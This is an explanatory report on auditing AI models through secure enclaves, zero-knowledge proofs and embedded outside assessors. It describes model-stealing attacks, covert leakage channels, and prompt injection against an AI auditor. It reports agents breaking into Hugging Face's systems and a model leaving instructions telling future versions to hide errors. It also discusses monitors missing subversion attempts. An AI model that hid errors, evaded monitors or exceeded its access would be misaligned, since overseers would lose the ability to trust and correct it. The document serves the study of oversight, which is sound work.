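Pour Demain's test used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. As released, the tool works only with the *residual stream*, the running set of values that each layer reads and adds to, which is enough for activation capture and steering. Unless Pour Demain extended the tool, the test did not cover expert routing or gradients.

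### The test on GLM-5.1

GLM-5.1's weights would fill 744 gigabytes if stored at one byte each. Pour Demain ran the model on eight H200 GPUs, which have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that GLM-5.1 ran 33–38% slower inside the enclave than outside it when the inspection tools were attached. They put the slowdown for ordinary use at about 5–7%. Both work at Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, so this account of the test comes from a vendor. They also give timings for three setups, apparently from a different model, which they do not name:

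| Setup | Outside the enclave | Inside | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording switched off, no tools | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Inspection tools attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The upper figure of 38% seems to belong to the unnamed model, which makes 33.4% the safer figure for GLM-5.1.

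Most of the slowdown comes from switching off the "recording" in the second row. To produce one token, a computer's main processor sends the GPU hundreds of separate instructions. An enclave hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows the delivery of every instruction. vLLM, the software that ran the model, normally avoids sending most of them by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction per token. The inspection tool attaches small programs that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replay skips those programs, so the tool has to switch the recording off. That alone causes the 33.1% slowdown in the second row, which was measured with no tools attached.

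Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that a single instruction on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips took 7.4 microseconds outside an enclave and 26 inside. For a token that needs 500 instructions, the total would rise from 3.7 to 13 milliseconds. With a recording, the processor sends one instruction, so the enclave adds only about 0.02 milliseconds. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, the enclave roughly doubled the time per instruction.

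The percentages in the table compare the same setup inside and outside the enclave, so they leave out a larger slowdown. Inspection inside the enclave takes almost five times as long as ordinary use outside it (2.168 seconds versus 0.445), and most of the increase comes from switching off the recording. *vLLM-Lens* reports a loss of only about 20% outside an enclave, in a test with 1,000 completions. The workload may explain the difference, since a GPU that handles many requests at once spends more of its time on arithmetic and less waiting for instructions.

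The 5–7% figure for ordinary use also depends on the workload. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. On Blackwell, Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens grew by as little as about 1% with software adapted to enclaves, but more than doubled with unadapted software and few simultaneous requests. They generally ran each setting only once. Both work at Tinfoil, which sells enclave services and so has little reason to exaggerate these costs.

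With a slowdown of a third, a 10-hour test would take less than 14 hours inside the enclave. Developers could probably reduce the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers under inspection, and the makers of a newer tool, *DMI*, claim it can capture activations with the recording left on.

The test provides better evidence about speed than about security, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and so there were no secret weights to protect. The same was true of the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2. The hardware also had a weakness that would matter for a secret model. Verma and Drean explain that Hopper GPUs exchange data with each other unencrypted even in protected mode, so someone with physical access to the machine might be able to read it. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic.

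The ICML paper calls the enclave technology "production-ready" but says that the interface for auditors still needs to be implemented and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between possible and existing secure auditing systems. Pour Demain has narrowed that gap for a public model. A harder test would use a secret model and have a skilled team try to extract parts of it undetected.

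### What outputs reveal about a model

Auditors would not need to see the weights to learn about them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out part of several commercial models from the output of their APIs. In its last step, a language model turns a list of activations *a* into a list of scores *s*, one for each token in its vocabulary:

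*s* = *W a*.

*W* is a table of weights with one row per token and one column per activation. The number of activations, called the model's *width*, is usually far smaller than the vocabulary.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its last step is

*s*₁ = *a*₁, *s*₂ = *a*₂, *s*₃ = *a*₁ + *a*₂, *s*₄ = *a*₁ − *a*₂.

Whatever the prompt, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is their difference. An outsider who collects enough scores will notice that only two of the four can vary independently, which reveals the width. Similarly, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192 produces a list of 100,000 scores for each prompt, but all these lists lie in a subspace with only 8,192 dimensions. Rounding errors move the lists slightly off this subspace, so the researchers looked for the point where each further dimension contributed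 sharply less.

The APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. The researchers got around this with a setting that let customers raise any token's score, which pushed it into the list. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last table of weights from two older OpenAI models, up to an unknown mixing of its columns, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last table would cost less than $2,000.

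The attack was much cheaper when a customer could raise scores and see probabilities in the same request, and the researchers suggested forbidding the combination as one defence. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder. Some providers now withhold the probabilities, which also makes it harder for auditors to detect model substitution, since it was easiest to detect with them.

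An auditor with the activations wouldn't need these methods. The width is the number of activations, and with the scores and final activations for 8,192 suitable prompts, the auditor could solve the equation for *W* and recover the table exactly, without the unknown mixing.

Gradients can reveal even more per request. Suppose a simple credit model calculates its score as 3 × income − 2 × debt. The gradient is (3, −2) for every applicant, so a single request reveals both weights. A large language model's gradient changes with each prompt and combines the weights of many layers, so it is much harder to interpret. Steering is also risky because the auditor can directly choose the values that enter the later layers, which should make those layers easier to imitate.

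### Controlling what leaves the enclave

The provider therefore needs *egress control*, rules and filters on what may leave the enclave. In Pour Demain's design, these controls restrict and monitor everything the auditor exports. How much they have to hold back depends on what the auditor asks for. Suppose an auditor captures the activations of one layer with a width of 8,192, stored at two bytes each, while the model processes a million tokens:

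8,192 × 2 bytes × 1,000,000 ≈ 16.4 GB.

The auditor can usually answer its question with far less:

| What leaves the enclave | Size |
|---|---|
| All activations of one layer | 16.4 GB |
| The average activations for two groups of prompts | 33 KB |
| A linear probe trained on the activations | 16 KB |
| A written verdict | 1 KB |
| A yes or no | 1 bit |

To check whether the model distinguishes tests from ordinary requests, for example, the auditor's code could train a probe on the model's activations inside the enclave and export only a measure of how well the probe separates the two. That result would be about 16 million times smaller than the activations used to produce it.

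A dishonest auditor could still hide information in a small output. If the code reports the probe's accuracy as 0.731846, the last four digits could carry about 13 bits of the model's weights. Requiring every accuracy to be rounded to a whole percentage leaves 101 possible values for each, which can carry fewer than 7 bits. The provider can also read the auditor's code before it runs, but doing so reveals what the auditor is looking for.

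Strict limits make the auditor's work harder too. In the sandbagging experiment, the auditors had trouble judging when to trust their probes, even though they could read the transcripts. An auditor who receives only an accuracy figure cannot see what caused a false alarm. One compromise would be to release the model's replies to the flagged prompts, as in the Gemini pilot, but withhold the activations.

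### How much protection a limit gives

The ICML paper claims that its egress controls bound the risk of extraction. The simplest bound of this type depends only on the number of bits that leave the enclave. If an auditor receives at most *b* bits, then

P(guessing the secret afterwards) ≤ 2^*b* × P(guessing it before).

An answer of *b* bits can multiply the auditor's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^*b*, because the auditor could have guessed the answer itself with at least a 1 in 2^*b* chance of being right. For example, a 10-bit answer can raise a one-in-a-billion chance to at most about one in a million.

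This strongly protects a complete set of weights. An auditor who received one kilobyte per verdict would need 744 million verdicts to copy GLM-5.1's 744 gigabytes. At 1,000 verdicts a day, that would take about 2,000 years. Compression would shorten this, but even a copy a tenth of the size would take about 200 years.

The bound holds only if the provider counts all the information that leaves its system. If the auditor's code can be written to finish in any one of 1,024 seconds, the finishing time can carry 10 bits, even if the result is a single yes or no. Error messages can also carry information. To prevent this, the provider could release every result at a fixed time and in a fixed format. It would also have to add up the bits over all runs, and over all auditors who might share their results.

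The bound also assumes that the enclave works. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that this technology is not enough on its own to secure an entire system.

A limit on quantity also does not account for how valuable each bit is. A kilobyte can hold a model's width, its number of layers and experts, and the outline of its training recipe. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the total size of the weights can be highly sensitive. An auditor who can ask for the activations of layer 40 knows that the model has at least 40 layers, unless the interface disguises the numbering. Trask and colleagues say that software to mask the model's architecture is future work for their own method.

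A competitor might not want an exact copy. It could train an imitation on much less data, and activations are valuable for this. *DMI* advertises its tool for "mining distillation datasets from hidden states", which means collecting activations to train another model. An auditor could collect very few activations under a limit of a few kilobytes per audit, but it might collect enough to be useful under a limit of several gigabytes, which is still far below the size of the weights.

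### An AI auditor inside the enclave

*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 proposal with an early prototype, takes egress control further and puts the auditor itself inside the enclave. The auditor is an open-weight language model that reads one party's private data and releases only a short answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The two parties write a plan that fixes the model, its instructions, any ordinary code and the permitted outputs. Both sign it.
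2. They check the enclave's attestation and send it their encrypted data.
3. The enclave checks each question against the plan, rejects any that fall outside it and runs the rest.
4. A final filter releases the agreed answer, which can be as short as a yes or no.

For example, an outside evaluator might want to check every week whether a company trains its models on their own written reasoning. The AI auditor could read the relevant code and records and answer yes or no. The evaluator would receive 52 bits a year. The filter can be ordinary code, so it can enforce the limit even if the language model malfunctions. The proposal's examples concern records and conversations, but a plan could also tell the AI auditor to examine activations.

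A language model can assess messy material that a fixed formula can't, but it makes mistakes. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of weekly checks, a company that follows the rules has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The proposal therefore includes an appeal. The accused company can correct an error in its data or suggest a second question that would clear up the misunderstanding, and the enclave evaluates either one privately. *Auditor in a box* argues that a wrongly accused party always has evidence that would clear it. That seems too optimistic, because the relevant records may be incomplete, or the AI auditor may lack the background knowledge to interpret them.

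A dishonest company could also file repeated appeals until one happened to work. To discourage this, a public ledger records every rejected attempt. For every successful appeal, the ledger also publishes a summary of a few words, which the language model writes inside the enclave. These summaries could leak private information, since five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to 66 bits, far more than the yes or no that the filter protects.

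The company could also attack the AI auditor with *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in the data that tell the model to report nothing wrong. Because the model is open, the company can rehearse the attack on its own copy until it works. The proposal suggests that the enclave choose at random between several models, and that each party add a secret filter that looks for hidden instructions. Random choice helps less than the proposal implies, because an attack that fools only one of five models will still succeed a fifth of the time. A majority vote of all five would be safer, since the attack would have to fool three.

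A closed model would be harder to practice against, but one party would then have to trust a model it couldn't inspect. The model's maker could have trained it to raise a false alarm whenever it detected a trade secret, such as a particular training method. An appeal would clear the company, but the alarm would already have revealed the secret.

The prototype is not ready to withstand any of these attacks. It runs complete examples in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no determined opponent has tested it.

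Even a secure version would depend on the data it received, and a company could remove the evidence from its records first. Connecting the enclave directly to the company's systems would make this harder, but would not show whether the same activity was happening elsewhere. To address this, the proposal uses a human evaluator with broad access to the company, who chooses the questions, connects the checks to the real systems and returns regularly to confirm that they are still connected. Between visits, the company could still move the activity to a system that no check covers.

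## Proving an audit result with zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the companies that make and run the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a protocol that uses these proofs to let a provider answer questions about its model and training data while keeping both secret.

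They considered two other ways to do this. A trusted third party could inspect everything, but both sides would have to trust it with the provider's trade secrets. Secure multi-party computation needs no third party, but they roughly estimate that training an eight-layer network this way, with protection against cheating, could require sending 5 petabytes of data and paying $450,000 in network charges.

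### The protocol

In the first part of ZkAudit, the provider proves how it trained the model:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to each item in its training data.
2. It puts the items in a random order, using public random bits that nobody could have predicted when it made the commitments.
3. It trains the model in that order and produces proofs that each step followed the stated procedure.
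4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The random order matters because a dishonest provider could otherwise plant a hidden behaviour in the model just by choosing the order of the training data.

In the second part, the auditor sends an *audit function*, a program that takes the data and the weights as inputs. For example, it might count the training images that resemble a particular photograph. The provider runs the program privately and publishes the output with a proof that it ran the program correctly and that the weights match the earlier commitment. The provider therefore can't switch models between the two parts.

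ZkAudit's proofs are *zk-SNARKs*, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check later without contacting the provider. The proof of one training step for an image classifier was 9 kilobytes, and checking it took 10 milliseconds. The proofs also depend on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together. The parameters are secure if at least one participant was honest.

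The auditor doesn't see the data or the weights but does learn the model's architecture, because the architecture determines which equations the proof has to satisfy.

### A neuron as a set of equations

ZkAudit's proof system can check whether equations made of additions and multiplications hold, and whether a value appears in a fixed table. The provider has to express the whole computation using these two kinds of checks.

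Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1.2 and 0.7 and gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.6. It computes 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. It then applies a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the provider first multiplies every value by a *scale factor*, here 10. The inputs become 12 and 7, the weights become 3 and 6, and the sum becomes 78. Each product contains the factor twice, so the provider has to divide the sum by 10 and round the result to 8.

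| Step | Secret values | What the proof system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 78 | 78 = 3 × 12 + 6 × 7 |
| Division by 10, with rounding | Result 8, remainder 6 | 2 × 78 + 10 = 20 × 8 + 6, and the remainder is between 0 and 19 |
| ReLU | 8 | The pair (8, 8) is in the table of ReLU inputs and outputs |

The second row uses a general formula for dividing *a* by *c* and rounding to the nearest whole number *b*:

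2*a* + *c* = 2*c* · *b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

Rounding is this complicated because the proof system uses *modular arithmetic*, in which numbers wrap around at a large prime. If the prime were 7, then 3 divided by 2 would be 5, because 2 × 5 = 10 and 10 wraps around to 3. This kind of division can't turn 7.8 into 8. The provider therefore supplies the result and the remainder, and the proof system checks them by multiplication. It must also check the size of the remainder, because otherwise the provider could claim a result of 7 with a remainder of 26, which satisfies the same equation.

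The ReLU and the check on the remainder both use tables with a row for every possible value. A larger scale factor makes the model more precise but requires larger tables. With a scale factor of 4,096, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds. The time nearly doubled with each doubling of the scale factor, reaching 328.3 seconds at 32,768.

Training needs this precision because each step changes the weights only slightly, and at low precision many of these changes would round to zero. The type of rounding also matters. When the researchers dropped the remainder instead of rounding to the nearest number, three image classifiers lost 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

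A real network produces an enormous number of these equations, and the auditor doesn't check them one by one. The proof system encodes the provider's values as polynomials, in such a way that all the equations hold only if certain polynomials are equal. It then compares the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

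*d* / *q*,

where *q* is the prime. With a degree of one million and a prime above 10^70, that is less than 1 in 10^64. The provider has to commit to its polynomials before it learns the point, so it can't choose them to fit.

### What ZkAudit costs

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the protocol on small models. They trained versions of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on three sets of photographs, and a recommender system on 900,188 film ratings. Using only whole numbers lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the recommender performed as well as it did with ordinary arithmetic.

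| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, provable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The researchers ran the training but only estimated the cost of proving all of it, from a cloud computer's rental price of $1.286 an hour. At 328 seconds per image, proving one pass over the 1,020 flower images would take 93 hours and cost about $120. They estimated that a provider willing to lose up to 1% in accuracy could prove a training run for as little as $282.

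They then priced several audits:

| Audit | Dataset | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Copyright, or differences between demographic groups | Flowers | $108 |
| Effect of changing the training | Film ratings | $8,456 |

The censorship audit asks whether a recommender ranks an item suspiciously low. The provider proves the model's scores for that item and for a random sample of others, which shows roughly what share of all items rank below it. The researchers chose the sample size *n* with Hoeffding's inequality,

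P(error > *ε*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

This gives 14,979 samples for at most a 10% chance of an error larger than 1 point. The actual error was 0.1 points, so a smaller sample would probably have been enough.

In the copyright audit, the provider proves that no training image is too similar to the rightsholder's work, based on features that a program extracts from each image. The protocol allows training to start from a public model that someone else trained. The audit would then miss any copyrighted images in that model's training data.

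The last audit requires training the model twice, with different data or settings, to see how the recommendations change. Its price of $8,456 implies that one proof of training for the recommender costs about $4,200, which the two censorship figures don't appear to include. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit for an S&P 500 company. But such a company's recommender would have far more users than the 6,040 in the film data, and the proof would cost correspondingly more.

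### Proofs of fairness

The $108 figure for demographic differences covers only the computation, since the researchers ran it on pictures of flowers. A lender would also have to prove the decisions that its model makes. Suppose it has committed to a model and to applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men. If the model approves *W* women and *M* men, a demographic parity gap of at most 5 points means

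−50 ≤ *M* − *W* ≤ 50.

This takes one subtraction and two range checks, so nearly all the computation goes into proving the 2,000 decisions. Proving a decision takes much less computation for a decision tree than for a neural network, because a tree reaches each decision through a few comparisons.

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Confidential-PROFITT, by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), lets a provider prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or the training data. Godinot and colleagues write that Franzese and colleagues (2025) instead certify fairness on the data that a model receives in deployment.

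The two kinds of proof can give different results for the same model. Suppose a decision tree approves 60% of the women and 62% of the men in the training data, a gap of 2 percentage points. The lender then starts advertising in another region, where the tree approves 45% of female applicants and 60% of male applicants. The gap among real applicants is now 15 points, but a proof about the training data would still be valid.

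A certificate based on deployment data can reveal this change only if it covers all the applicants. If the lender left out some of the women it refused, the gap would look small again. One remedy would be to give each applicant a receipt they could use to check that the lender had counted their case.

Godinot and colleagues object that cryptographic methods like these typically need the provider's active cooperation and may take a lot of computation. Their own protocol, R2esPIR, also needs cooperation but takes much less computation. Unlike a proof, it can't show that the provider's answers came from a particular model.

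### The largest language models so far

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters as "computationally prohibitive". By November, two systems had produced such proofs on a single GPU. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares them with zkLLM, a system from 2024:

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
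|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMa-2-13B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 32.5 billion | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Text | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| GPU | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Proving time | 803 s | 92.5 s | 223 s |
| Does the proof hide the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick is the largest of these models. Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for providers to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's technical report, that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens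 with Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for a single request of about that length, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing verification method.

Maverick sends each token to only a few of its experts, which reduces computation. The largest *dense* models Solberg tested, which use all their weights for every token, have about 32 billion parameters. Solberg works at MoonMath.ai, the company that built Sable.

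Sable is fast partly because it uses a prime of only 31 bits, which fits easily into a computer's basic unit of arithmetic. With such a small prime, an ordinary sum inside the model could wrap around, and a false equation might then appear to hold, so Solberg had to prove limits on the size of every value. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and after about 20,000 proofs an outsider might be able to recover a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore suitable for checking a company that hosts an open-weight model, but not yet for auditing a closed one.

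### How far this is from frontier models

Developers of the most advanced closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes. The open-weight GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain tested in an enclave, has 744 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Maverick.

The length of the text may be a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Sable has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens, but a test with about 32,000 ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte GPU. A language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of the same total length.

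Proofs also take much more computation than the replies themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use, whereas an enclave often adds only a few percent. Before producing any proofs, the provider must spend about 39 minutes committing to the weights. That commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds without a GPU.

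These costs are manageable for an audit with a limited number of questions. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for 1,000 conversations of that length would take one GPU about 26 hours and cost $64. A commercial service that proved every reply would need dozens of times its current computing capacity.

Sable also loses some accuracy because it proves a whole-number version of the model. That version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The difference was smaller on tasks with definite answers. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

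Proofs of training are much further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for training language models by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the results. Some figures for inference are also projections. *NanoZK* (2026) estimates its GPU times for a model the size of GPT-2 from measurements of smaller models on CPUs.

At Sable's best rate for Qwen2.5-32B, a rough estimate is that proving only the model's predictions on one trillion training tokens would take one GPU about 490 years, or 10,000 GPUs about 18 days. The provider would also have to prove the gradient calculations and every weight update, probably with greater precision.

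### What a proof leaves open

A provider that trains on a copyrighted photograph but leaves it out of the committed data can't produce a valid proof of training, because the weights didn't come from that data alone. But it could train on altered copies, or on pictures generated by another model that had learned from the photograph.

The proof also can't show that the committed data is genuine. If a lender invents 2,000 applicants, a proof about them is as valid as one about real people. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data, and that a complete audit must also verify the data's source and how the provider prepared it. If a credit bureau had signed each real record, the lender could prove that all the signatures were valid without revealing the records. The lender could still leave out unfavourable records unless the bureau also confirmed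 how many there should be.

The auditor also has to choose the right audit function. The copyright audit depends on a measure of similarity, which might miss a heavily cropped copy or flag an innocent photograph of the same flower. The censorship audit examines the model's ranking, so it would not detect a separate rule that removed posts after the model had ranked them. An auditor who can't look through the data may not think to ask about such a rule.

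A provider can refuse a function that reveals too much, such as one that outputs the training data. But functions that look harmless separately can reveal a person's record when their outputs are combined, as two averages could on Dailymotion. Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the outputs, so they don't prevent this.

Finally, a provider can still serve its customers a different model from the one it committed to. Statistical tests can detect some substitutions. A proof for each reply would give much stronger evidence, but it has to cover the whole reply. In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof checked only one token. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly, and a reply cut short still passes as complete. Sable's proofs cover every token and the point where the reply ends.

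The provider would also have to serve customers the version of the model that it can prove. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the preferred token of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. This is unsurprising, because the whole-number and ordinary versions prefer different tokens at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions, according to Solberg. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) tries to prove ordinary replies directly, but it reports a full proof only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and that proof took 450 seconds.

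FlashProve's software could contain mistakes as well. Its developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify the protocol's security. According to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the code people run all match.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs are best for audits on demand. It recommends enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware, and random checks for services that handle a constant stream of requests. For random checks, the provider could commit to every prompt and reply, and the auditor could then choose 1% of them for the provider to prove. With FlashProve's overhead, this would take 0.7 to 0.9 times as much GPU time as the service itself. If the provider had used another model for 300 replies, the chance of selecting at least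 one of them would be

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Customers would need a way to check that the committed replies match the ones they received. Otherwise the provider could commit to replies from the approved model and send customers different ones.

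## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An auditor can use a zero-knowledge proof only for questions that can be written as a program, and no program can settle whether a company's training has taught a model to work against its own safeguards. The evidence is in training records, test results, monitoring logs and what staff remember, and somebody has to go through it and follow up whatever looks odd. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would do this kind of work from inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

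Here, contracts take the place of the enclaves and proofs used in the earlier cases, and determine what the assessors may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. A person can pursue an unexpected lead, which agreed code can't do. But the copy problem returns in full, because an assessor who has read a trade secret still knows it after the assessment ends. The companies have therefore tried to limit both what assessors learn and what they publish.

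### Six days on site

OpenAI had already let three outside researchers investigate an incident that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The researchers did not have time to read all the evidence themselves. At one record a minute for eight hours a day, the three of them could have read 8,640 records in six days. They acknowledged in their report that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered much poorer than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the field lacks good ways to understand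 what AI agents are trying to do when many of them work together.

With more days, people could have checked more of the agents' summaries, which would have helped with the first problem but less with the second. The report's conclusions about the agents' aims would probably be less reliable than its record of events no matter how much material OpenAI had shown the researchers.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones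 affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose any redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing.

### The pledge and the argument over publication

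In September Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. On the 12th OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would too, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

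Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

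The companies worried most that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked, and another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

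These are reasonable concerns, but sometimes the information a company wants to keep secret is also the evidence that its model is dangerous. For example, a company's trade-secret formula for rewarding a model during training might accidentally give it points for hiding mistakes, making the model dangerous. An evaluator could report that training rewards concealment without publishing the formula, but readers would have to take that conclusion on trust. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps do lead to arguments and redactions.

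### Apollo's four claims

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the agreements that resulted. Each has a different subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Time or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Six people for four months |
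| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Versions of one model, records of its work, monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |

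Apollo has the longest list of questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI had itself reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar during training. The model began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

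The agreement turns the goal into four claims for Apollo to test, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement. In slightly different words, they are:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

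The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors catch each attempt with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all of *k* attempts is

(1 − *d*)^*k*.

If a model makes five attempts, monitors that catch 20% of attempts have a 33% chance of missing all five, while monitors that catch 90% have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Clean logs are therefore good evidence only if Apollo has first shown that the monitors work. These figures assume that each attempt is caught or missed independently. The real chances of missing all five may be higher, because a model that has found one way around a monitor can use it again.

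To test the claims, Apollo may read relevant code and datasets, see the results of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) together with the model's reasoning, and prompt *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training. With checkpoints, Apollo could find when a behaviour first appeared and look for the cause in the training data from that period.

The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. That last promise is hard to enforce, since Apollo can't inspect a withheld document to judge OpenAI's reason.

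Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This right, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", is an improvement on the summer's monitoring exercise.

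### What employees may tell an assessor

OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

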